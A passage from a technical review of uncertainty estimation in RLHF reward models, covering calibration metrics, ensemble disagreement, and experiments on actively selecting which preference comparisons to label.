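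*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to compare uncertainty methods on artificial classification problems with two input features. A random network generated the labels, so the researchers knew the true probabilities and could measure how far each method's loss exceeded the lowest possible loss.

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Excess loss, one label | Excess loss, ten labels |
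|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with fixed random networks added | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods' results are nearly the same in the first three numerical columns but differ in the last. An ordinary ensemble predicted ten labels together only slightly better than a single network did, while adding a random component that training never changes reduced the excess loss by a quarter.

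The researchers then had every method except the very slow Monte Carlo one choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. The amount of reward each method missed correlated strongly with its loss on ten labels but had no significant correlation with its loss on one label.

### Which labels to predict together

Repeated votes on one pair aren't enough to test a model's uncertainty estimates. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that ignores its input and assumes one unknown rate applies everywhere. If the true rates are independent across inputs and uniformly distributed, this model gets the best possible score on repeated labels for any one input. But it would be useless for reward learning, because after a vote for the first response in one pair, it would predict that the first response is more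 likely to win in each of the other pairs.

Drawing the inputs independently also fails, but because labels on unrelated inputs carry little information about one another. A good joint prediction is therefore close to the product of the single predictions. For example, ten random draws with replacement from a bag of 1,000 coins with unknown biases have only a 4% chance of including the same coin twice.

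The paper's remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and draws all ten labels from those two. The researchers tried it on logistic regression, the same kind of model as Bradley-Terry with a linear head. With five or more input features, the losses of the best possible predictor and one that always answers 0.50 differed by less than a factor of two, even with 10,000 labels on independent inputs. Dyadic sampling separated them with ten labels. The researchers call dyadic sampling a heuristic and note that a method could do well on it but badly on larger sets of inputs.

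Some evidence suggests that these results extend beyond artificial problems. On ten small real datasets, mostly images, the methods again performed about equally when predicting single labels but differed widely when predicting labels jointly. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same pattern for a large image classifier. Adding an epinet left the ordinary log-loss almost unchanged but lowered the joint log-loss below that of a 100-member ensemble.

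In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) applied dyadic joint log-loss to reward models. They trained a single head and an ensemble of ten heads on 40,000 comparisons, all using the frozen features of Google's small Gemini Nano model. The two had similar losses on single labels, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss. The researchers call this a sanity check, which seems right. It shows that the heads' disagreement contains some information about gaps in what the model has learned, but a point estimate is a weak baseline on this test because it has to treat every label as independent. They also used the joint loss to choose the learning rates.

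They simulated raters by drawing labels from the probabilities of a larger reward model, so they could generate as many votes on a pair as they needed. Real preference datasets rarely contain more than a few votes per pair. The tests on real images dealt with this limit by treating each recorded label as certain, which is reasonable for a picture of a digit. Doing the same for preferences would make evenly split raters look unanimous, and the fair-coin model would score worse even when it was right.

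### Calibration and confident mistakes

Most studies of reward models therefore use measures that need only one label per pair. The usual one is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into $M$ bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction $\bar p_m$ in each bin with the observed frequency $\bar y_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\big|$$

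where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in the bin and $n$ is the total. If raters choose the first response 62% of the time where the model predicted 70%, that bin's gap is 0.08. Calibration is easy to achieve without knowing anything. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, since either response could come first, and on such a set a model that always predicts 0.50 has an ECE of exactly zero.

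*RewardUQ* also tests the bounds. Each method gives a response a score interval $r \pm \beta u$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\beta$ a chosen multiplier. The intervals for two responses give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that raters prefer the first one. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) penalises a lower bound only where it exceeds the observed frequency:

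$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\max\big(\underline{p}_m - \bar y_m,\, 0\big)$$

Here the bins group the lower bounds, and $\underline{p}_m$ is the average lower bound in bin $m$. The upper bounds give the same value because every pair appears in both orders.

A low EBCE is weak evidence that the uncertainty is informative. Bounds of zero and one on every pair would get a perfect score. A model that outputs no uncertainty has bounds equal to its predictions, so its EBCE is half its ECE. For example, a point estimate with an ECE of 0.08 would get an EBCE of 0.04.

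The more demanding measures test whether the model is confident when its predictions are correct and uncertain when they are wrong. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs where the prediction is confident and correct, and the confident-false rate is the share where it is confident and wrong. A good method has a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate.

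To compare methods by a single number, the paper combines these rates with the accuracy $W$:

$$\frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{W + 0.2(1-W)} - \frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-W) + 0.2W}$$

This ranking score can favour a model with no uncertainty estimate. Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, and is confident about 400 of its correct predictions and 40 of its mistakes. Its confident predictions are 91% accurate, and it scores 0.37. If it reported zero uncertainty everywhere, every prediction would count as confident and the score would rise to 0.40. The paper says that its score involves trade-offs, and that a version with 1 in place of 0.2 would depend only on accuracy if the uncertainty were zero everywhere.

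Confidence in this sense also depends on the gap between the scores. If a method gave every response the same uncertainty, its confident predictions would be those with the largest gaps, which a developer can find with one reward model. To show that the estimated uncertainty adds something, a method's confident predictions have to be more accurate than the same number of predictions chosen by gap alone.

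Conformal prediction provides a guarantee about a model's intervals by widening them until they contain the target share of a held-out calibration set. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build a reward model this way and distinguish two kinds of coverage. Marginal coverage of 90% means that 90% of intervals contain the true reward on average, so they can still miss it on every response of some unusual type. Conditional coverage requires 90% for each kind of input, and their proof of it holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. Both guarantees assume new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that distribution.

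### An ensemble that chose no better than chance

Gleave and Irving carried out the first serious test for language reward models. They built ensembles from small language models in DeepMind's Gopher family, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained weights but had its own random final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. They also bootstrapped the data by giving each comparison a weight of zero or two for each member, with equal odds.

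The task was to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. The training pool had 92,858 comparisons and the test set had 50,719. A separate set of 2,284 comparisons of news summaries tested the models on unfamiliar text.

If disagreement identifies what the model doesn't know, labels on pairs where the members disagree should teach it more than labels on random pairs. Gleave and Irving let the 417-million-parameter ensemble collect 4,096 labels. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and used one of three rules to pick one:

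- Uncertainty sampling took the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 0.50.
- Thompson sampling chose a random member and took the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward.
- The variance rule took the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.

None of the rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than picking pairs at random, over five training runs each. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on the news summaries.

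The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated when it had trained on all the data, and calibration improved with more parameters and more comparisons. The ensemble could therefore estimate roughly how often it would be wrong, but this didn't help it find the pairs worth labelling. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because it favoured pairs that people disagreed about. The variance rule should have avoided such pairs, so its failure needed another explanation.

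### Disagreement compared with known error

Gleave and Irving considered three explanations. The disagreement might be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the selection rules might use the disagreement badly, or all the comparisons might be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than choosing at random.

To test the estimates directly, they replaced the human raters with an oracle, a reward model trained on all the human comparisons. They drew artificial labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities and trained new ensembles on a subset of the data. Since the oracle's probabilities were the truth in this setup, they could compute the ensemble's error on each pair as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. They then calculated the rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' predictions, which is 1 if both put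 the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

The correlation between estimated uncertainty and real error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value Gleave and Irving found. It also increased modestly with the size of the network. Bootstrapping seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that the estimates were better than chance but poor, explaining at most 13% of the variation in error, and that this was largely why the selection rules had failed.

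A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence against the ensemble than it seems, because even a perfect posterior would have a correlation well below 1. A posterior gives the typical size of an error, but the actual error on a pair is one random draw. Suppose the errors in the margin are Gaussian with mean zero, and their standard deviation is twice as large on half of the pairs as on the other half. The exact standard deviations would then have a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the size of the errors. If the standard deviation were four times as large on half of the pairs, the correlation would be 0.60. To judge the ensemble, one would need to know how much the true uncertainty varied between pairs.

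Other features of the test could have made the ensemble look better than it was. The oracle was a reward model trained on these comparisons, so any mistake it shared with the ensemble counted as correct. The variance of a predicted probability and the KL divergence for a given error in the margin also both tend to be larger near 0.50, where the sigmoid is steepest. Some of the correlation may come from this alone.

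Gleave and Irving's main explanation was that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They also extrapolated that ensembles of thousands might be good enough, but that seems doubtful if the extra members come from the same training procedure. A standard deviation computed from 42 members is typically within about 11% of the value for an unlimited number, so adding members would mostly give a more precise estimate of the same inadequate disagreement.

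They did not test their explanation by pretraining several models. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving called the work a partial negative result. He thought the common starting point was part of the reason but wasn't confident it was the only one. When Eisenstein and colleagues later varied the pretraining seed, the reward models disagreed with each other more and the resulting policies were better. This supports the explanation, though Eisenstein and colleagues didn't measure whether the additional disagreement was on the pairs with the largest errors.

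The paper also lists limits on how far its result applies. It tested only ensembles, on one fairly narrow task where random selection may be unusually hard to beat. The selection rules could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and a system that generated new pairs might find more informative ones.

### Four methods on newer backbones

*RewardUQ*, published four years later, compared several methods with one training and evaluation procedure:

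| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | Disagreement among 20 small networks on a frozen backbone | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter ensemble | Disagreement among eight LoRA adapters | 4 billion |
| Dropout with DPO | Variation over 20 random masks | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation without the weights for each comparison | 32 billion |

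The researchers used two families of backbone, Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2. Qwen3 is a series of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

They tuned each method's settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons. They excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, and from the rest chose the one with the best ranking score. To see whether the results depended on the data, they also trained on two other preference datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The final test was RewardBench, a standard benchmark that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

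The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Part of its lead could come from the multiplier $\beta$, which was 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the head ensemble and dropout. A smaller multiplier makes more predictions count as confident, which can raise the ranking score, as in the earlier example with zero uncertainty.

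The backbone mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork reward model raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate. The head ensemble and the Bayesian head both gained a lot from a tuned backbone but did worse than adapters and dropout on the general Qwen3 models. The paper concludes that most earlier work, which began with general language models, could have done better by starting from a tuned reward model.

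This is good advice for accurate predictions, but it is less useful for estimating uncertainty. Neither kind of head can reveal mistakes that the frozen backbone learned in its earlier training.

Larger models brought diminishing returns in the ranking score. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Calibration was mostly reasonable, with an ECE typically below 0.10 and an EBCE typically below 0.04, but the EBCE rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. By the calculation above, though, a point estimate with an ECE below 0.08 would also have an EBCE below 0.04.

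*RewardUQ* deliberately did not use the estimates to select labels or train a policy. The researchers argued that reinforcement learning has too many other sources of variation to show how good the estimates are.

### How much has changed since 2022

*RewardUQ* doesn't overturn the earlier negative result, because it measures different things. Gleave and Irving's ensemble was also well calibrated on average, but its disagreement did not correlate strongly with its error on individual pairs. *RewardUQ* doesn't report that correlation. Its confident-true and confident-false rates are closer to that measure, but they also depend on the score gap and the choice of $\beta$. *RewardUQ* also doesn't test Gleave and Irving's explanation, since none of its ensembles combines separately pretrained backbones.

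*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained an ensemble of five preference models on UltraFeedback comparisons relabelled by an oracle. Each model judges two responses together instead of scoring them separately. The researchers then sorted 37,614 comparisons on unseen prompts by the variance of the models' predictions. Accuracy was 75.7% overall, but fell steadily from 92.0% in the tenth with the lowest variance to 59.4% in the tenth with the highest.

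A developer could use this clear relationship to find predictions that are likely to be wrong. But they might have found many of the same pairs with a single model, by looking for probabilities near 0.50. If the members' margins have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every pair, their predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.12 where the average is 0.50 and only about 0.03 where it is 0.95. Sorting by variance would then put the pairs near 0.50 last, and accuracy would fall as variance rose, even though the members disagreed equally about every margin. A better test would compare pairs with the same average prediction and check whether those with more disagreement have larger errors.

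Even the group with the lowest variance had an error rate of 8%. Afrin and Shihab warn that discarding cases with high disagreement can remove difficult cases while keeping the confident mistakes, which matter most once a policy starts to exploit them. All these tests used responses from existing datasets, so they don't show whether disagreement still predicts error on responses from a policy trained against the reward model.

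A less direct test is to use the uncertainty estimates to select which comparisons to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) evaluates selection rules by the reward models and policies trained on the selected data, and other recent experiments have reported large reductions in the number of labels needed. If a selection rule works better with an ensemble's disagreement than with a single model's predictions, that is evidence that the disagreement contains useful information, even when the true error is unknown.

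## Choosing which comparisons to label

In active learning, a developer uses a reward model's posterior to estimate which labels would be most informative, and so might need fewer of them. Choosing comparisons with Gleave and Irving's ensemble worked no better than choosing them at random, but in later experiments the reported reduction in labels has ranged from tenfold to none.

### Rules for picking a pair

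In most of these experiments, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a selection rule picks two of them for a rater to compare. Let $p_k$ be the probability, according to ensemble member or posterior sample $k$, that the rater prefers the first response, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these $K$ probabilities.

- Random selection takes any two responses and needs no reward model.
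- Least-confident selection takes the pair with a predicted probability closest to 0.50. One reward model is enough.
- Boltzmann selection also needs only one reward model. It draws responses with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/T}$. At a low temperature $T$ it nearly always takes the two highest-scoring responses, and at a high temperature it is almost random.
- Maximum variance takes the pair for which $p_k$ varies most across the members.
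- Expected information gain takes the pair with the largest value of $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$, where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a label.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a member at random and takes the response that this member scores highest. It then draws further members until one of them ranks a different response highest, and takes that response too.

Maximum variance, information gain and double Thompson sampling all need an ensemble or a posterior. Unlike least-confident selection, variance and information gain can distinguish divided raters from missing evidence, and they usually favour similar pairs. For small disagreements the information gain is approximately

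$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_k[p_k]}{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

so it gives more weight than the variance does to pairs where the average prediction is close to zero or one.

### Labels on responses that nobody will use

A pair can be informative about the reward model without helping anyone find a good response. Suppose three parameter settings are equally likely and give five responses to one prompt these scores:

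| Response | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| D | −2.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| E | −5.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 | −4.0 |

Least-confident selection picks A and B, since A's predicted chance of winning is 0.52. Boltzmann selection at a low temperature usually picks them too. But all three settings make the same prediction for this pair, so its label can't help distinguish the settings.

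Maximum variance and information gain both select the pair D and E. Its variance is 0.18, compared with 0.13 for A and C, and its information gain is 0.46, compared with 0.30. But D and E are both far worse than A. A will still have the highest expected score whichever of the two the rater prefers, so the label has no value for this prompt.

Double Thompson sampling picks A and C, the only responses that rank highest under at least one parameter setting. If the rater prefers C, C's expected score rises from 2.3 to 4.2 and the developer should switch to it. The label raises the expected score of the chosen response by 0.40 on average across the rater's two possible answers.

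Information about poor responses can be useful. The same parameters score responses to every prompt, so the feature that separates D from E might also separate two good answers to another question. A policy in training might also start producing more responses like D if the reward model overrates them.

### From disagreement to Thompson sampling

Deep reward modelling has used this idea from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using human comparisons of short clips. They trained an ensemble of reward models and sent raters the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. Cercola and colleagues describe this as a crude approximation to maximising information, and note that it made performance worse on some tasks in the 2017 experiments.

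Dwaracherla and colleagues reported the first large reduction in the number of labels needed for language models. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two for comparison. The simulated raters, based on the larger Gemini Pro, chose between them noisily, so two labels for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average. The researchers updated their ten-head reward model after every 32 labels. To measure progress, they used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses and recorded how often the simulated raters preferred it to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

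Double Thompson sampling matched the performance of 30,000 randomly selected comparisons with about a tenth as many. It also needed far fewer labels than Boltzmann selection, the best rule the researchers found that used only one reward model. The result against Boltzmann selection matters more for judging the posterior than the tenfold figure, because both rules concentrate on promising responses but only double Thompson sampling uses uncertainty. Maximum variance did very well at first but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept gathering information that didn't help to find good responses, as in the example with D and E.

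The set-up favoured active selection in two ways. First, the final choice depended on how well the reward model ranked the best few of 100 responses, and a random pair has only a 0.9% chance of falling entirely within the top ten. Second, the training procedure kept only the latest 3,200 comparisons, so a learner with 30,000 random labels never trained on all of them together. This may have made random selection look less efficient than it is.

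Cercola and colleagues combined the two approaches in a much smaller experiment, using their last-layer Laplace approximation. They chose one response by Thompson sampling and the other by a mix of two scores, one that favours strong rivals and one that favours high variance in the predicted preference. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and they used another reward model in place of human raters.

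With 1,400 labels, the reward model's accuracy, averaged over three runs, was between 57.7% and 59.7% depending on the mixture, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, it was between 58.7% and 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for random pairs, but this was a single run. Accuracy for random pairs fell despite the extra labels, so differences of a point or two mean little. Every mixture did better than random pairs at both label counts, which is encouraging, but the experiment is too small to show which mixture works best.

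### A policy that improves as labels arrive

Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model that wrote the responses fixed in all their experiments. Asghari and colleagues, from the same research group, also trained it. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and took training prompts from a set of 200,000 on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied the labels.

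They compared four procedures:

- Offline training collects all the comparisons from the starting policy, then fits a reward model, then trains the policy.
- Periodic training repeats this process every 25,600 labels, using responses from the latest policy but retraining both models from their starting points.
- Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses and a random two go to the rater.
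- Information-directed exploration is online training with one change to the queries. Instead of a random pair, it selects the pair out of the 120 possible ones for which the predicted preference varies most across 100 ensemble members.

In online training, each policy update compares two responses and uses $p - \frac12$ as the reward signal, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. Each pair is used in both orders, so the two responses receive equal and opposite signals. In earlier online algorithms, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every signal, which makes the sum of the two signals slightly positive.

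With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The same simulated raters that supplied the labels judged each trained policy against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. The result is strong evidence that the procedure learns the simulated preferences efficiently. But these raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real people don't, and the evaluation can't detect a policy that exploits errors in the simulator.

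### How much of the saving comes from uncertainty

The tenfold reduction in labels comes from two changes, online training and uncertainty-based selection. Online training with random pairs already did much better than offline training, and selecting pairs by variance improved results further. A developer who already trains online should therefore expect adding an ensemble to reduce labels by less than 90%. The paper shows these improvements only as learning curves and doesn't quantify either change's contribution.

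The gain from the ensemble doesn't seem to come from a larger reward model. Information-directed exploration used a head with two hidden layers for its point estimate, while the other procedures used a linear head. However, the researchers report that the larger head didn't help those procedures.

Some of the benefit may come from variety rather than uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues illustrate their rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would be useless, and random selection will sometimes pick such pairs. But the researchers selected these examples with an ensemble that had not yet seen any labels, and disagreement between untrained heads can only reflect how differently the backbone represents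 the two responses. A rule that avoids near-identical responses might therefore provide part of the benefit with less compute and no posterior.

The choice of query may also affect the policy directly. In online training, each queried pair goes into the policy update as well as the reward model's training data. If information-directed exploration also uses its queried pairs in the policy update, the policy learns from pairs with clearer contrasts, which could help even if the labels were no more informative.

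### Projecting a thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need one million labels to match offline training on one billion. This thousandfold figure is an extrapolation. For each procedure, they fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. If the two procedures have exponents $b_{\text{active}}$ and $b_{\text{offline}}$, the number of offline labels that matches $n$ active ones grows in proportion to $n$ raised to the power $b_{\text{active}}/b_{\text{offline}}$.

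If the saving grows from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at one million, the ratio between the exponents is about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. With the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230 times at one million, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500 times.

The thousandfold projection also requires the offline curve to continue for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The formula assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but all the learning curves in Dwaracherla and colleagues' earlier experiments appeared to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If the active method levelled off first, the projected saving would shrink or disappear. The thousandfold saving is an extrapolation, unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured with simulated raters.

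### Batches that repeat themselves

Human raters work in parallel, so developers usually choose a batch of comparisons before seeing any labels. The pairs that look most informative individually may then all provide the same information.

Suppose a batch has room for ten labels and the posterior is Gaussian. One kind of pair has a margin with variance 2, like the short correct answer in the toy reward model, and another kind depends on an unrelated feature and has variance 1. A rule that scores each pair separately fills the batch with ten pairs of the first kind. If predicted preferences stay close to 0.50, this lowers the first variance to 0.33 and leaves the second at 1. A rule that recalculates the variance after each choice takes six pairs of the first kind and four of the second, which lowers both variances to 0.50. The recalculation doesn't need the labels, because in this approximation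 the variance depends only on which pairs are in the batch.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), Melo, Tigas and colleagues found this problem in the summarisation data that Gleave and Irving had used. The pool contained about 92,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts. They used an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model to select batches of 320 comparisons by expected information gain. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times. On Reddit summaries, this selection method was no better than random selection.

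Melo and colleagues address this problem by adding a second score, which is higher for prompts whose features are far from those of prompts already selected. They update this score after each choice within the batch, but update the ensemble's uncertainty only when the labels arrive. The combined rule matched random selection with 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which the training data did not include. Removing either score made the results worse, and replacing epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty made them much worse, presumably because the rule then chose many pairs on which raters disagreed.

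These results are more relevant to practice than the simulated ones because the labels came from people. The reduction in labels needed on Reddit summaries was also similar with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters. However, Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted labels, and its log-loss improved by a few hundredths over the whole experiment. They did not train a policy, so it isn't clear how much difference a user would notice.

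Repetition probably doesn't fully explain Gleave and Irving's null result. They picked each comparison from 16 random candidates, so their selection was much less concentrated than taking the top 320 from the whole pool.

### Spending labels on near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that reducing uncertainty everywhere is the wrong goal if the developer only wants to know which response wins. Suppose one pair has an estimated margin of 3, give or take 2.5, and another has a margin of 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already settled. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the pair with the largest value of

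$$\text{width of the uncertainty} - |\text{estimated margin}|$$

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. The rule combines a measure of epistemic uncertainty with the preference for close calls in least-confident selection.

They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, the reward model has $d$ unrelated parameters, and each pair depends on only one of them. All the margins are 1 except one small margin, $\varepsilon$. A rule based only on the width needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get every sign right, while theirs needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 parameters and a smallest margin of 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a more elaborate version of the algorithm, they also prove that the main term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of the best possible if the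 true margins are bounded.

In tests on recorded human preferences, with a linear head on a frozen Gemma backbone, the simple rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection, least-confident selection and three other rules. Its reward models also tended to choose better responses out of eight, as judged by two larger reward models, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. In a separate test on artificial data, least-confident selection did much worse than every other method because it used most of its labels on close comparisons that all depended on the same feature, and so learned little about other features.

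The proofs assume that a linear reward function generates the preferences, with no exact ties. They also treat all sign errors as equally bad, which can waste labels. If no other pair provides evidence, establishing the sign of a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 votes, compared with about 14 for a margin of 1. Yet choosing the wrong response in the first case reduces reward by only 0.1 units. A developer who cares about the quality of the chosen response should often leave near-ties unresolved.

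### An experiment that random selection won

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection with online DPO, which needs no separate reward model. The current policy generated the responses throughout training. The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and reward models or GPT-5 models acted as judges.

The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of its starting model, averaged over three runs, in the six settings with a GPT-5 judge.

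| Task and policy | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

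Random selection did better in every row. With reward models as judges, the results were mixed and sometimes meaningless. In one run, Gemma-2B ended up producing only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%.

Active selection did seem to prevent some collapses of this kind. On the harmlessness task with the same judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection and hardly changed with active selection. But in one of the instruction-following settings, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. The results varied so much between the three runs that it is hard to conclude either method is more stable.

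Active selection was also slower. Each cycle of choosing a query and updating the policy took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra three minutes of computing could still be worthwhile if they saved a careful human judgement, which Gleave and Irving estimate takes about five minutes. They are harder to justify when another model provides the label.

However, this experiment doesn't test uncertainty about reward parameters. The selection rule first kept the prompts where the policy's responses had the highest entropy. Entropy measures how varied a policy's output is, and it can be high even when the preferences are well known. Oh and colleagues also sum entropy over the words of a response, which tends to favour prompts with long answers.

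The rule then kept the pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO infers from the policy. This is almost the reverse of least-confident selection. In the Laplace approximation, a label on a pair with a margin of 3 carries only about a fifth as much information as a label on a pair with a margin of zero. The label is very informative if it contradicts the prediction, but that should rarely happen if the model is well calibrated. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule.

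### What theory guarantees

Theoretical work measures exploration by regret, the total amount by which the policies used during learning fall short of the best one. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, the policy isn't improving. If it grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per round shrinks tenfold with every hundredfold increase in rounds.

Optimism, a popular way to keep regret low, treats an uncertain response as if it were about as good as the data allow. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that this can fail when the feedback consists of comparisons. Suppose one response is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. An optimistic policy may favour the two poor responses because their values relative to the good one are still uncertain. If both responses in each query come from that policy,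 the rater keeps comparing the poor responses with each other, which never reduces the uncertainty about how they compare with the good one.

Li and Yan prove that one such algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying half a unit or more below the best policy for $\frac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible under the algorithm's assumptions and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 20, that is about 240 million rounds. Comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference policy doesn't solve the problem, because if the reference is poor, the new response nearly always wins and the label provides little information.

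They solve this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that this method's regret grows no faster than about $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ for the small values of $\beta$ that developers typically use. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound for a form of Thompson sampling in tasks with many steps. They also recommend drawing one item from a newer policy and the other from an older one.

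These results are useful mainly as a warning about which pairs to compare. Li and Yan's bound applies to a fixed list of responses without prompts, and part of it grows with the square of the number of responses, which is enormous for text. Feng and Fu's algorithm samples from the exact posterior, which isn't available for a large network. Neither result guarantees that an ensemble of heads will reduce the number of labels needed.

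### Why the results differ

The four largest language-model experiments differed in almost every part of the set-up.

| Experiment | Source of labels | Pairs to choose from | Basis for choosing | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Larger reward model | 100 responses from a fixed model | Ten ensemble heads | About 90% against random pairs |
| Asghari and colleagues | Larger reward model | 16 responses from the current policy | 100 ensemble heads | Over 90% against offline training |
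| Melo and colleagues | People | About 92,000 existing pairs | Ensemble and variety of prompts | 33% against random pairs |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | Responses from the current policy | Policy entropy and reward margin | None against random pairs |

The most obvious explanation for Oh and colleagues' result is how they chose which comparisons to label. Their rule could fail even if a good posterior would have helped.

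They offer a different explanation, that the current policy's responses are already so informative that random pairs are hard to improve on. This is plausibly part of the answer. Random pairs from a fixed model seldom include its best responses, so a selection rule can improve on them a lot. As a policy improves during training, random pairs increasingly consist of good responses. That would also explain why maximum variance worked well for Asghari and colleagues after falling behind in the earlier experiment, since there were fewer poor responses to waste labels on. But their ensemble still improved on random pairs from the current policy, so online training doesn't entirely remove the benefit of selecting pairs.

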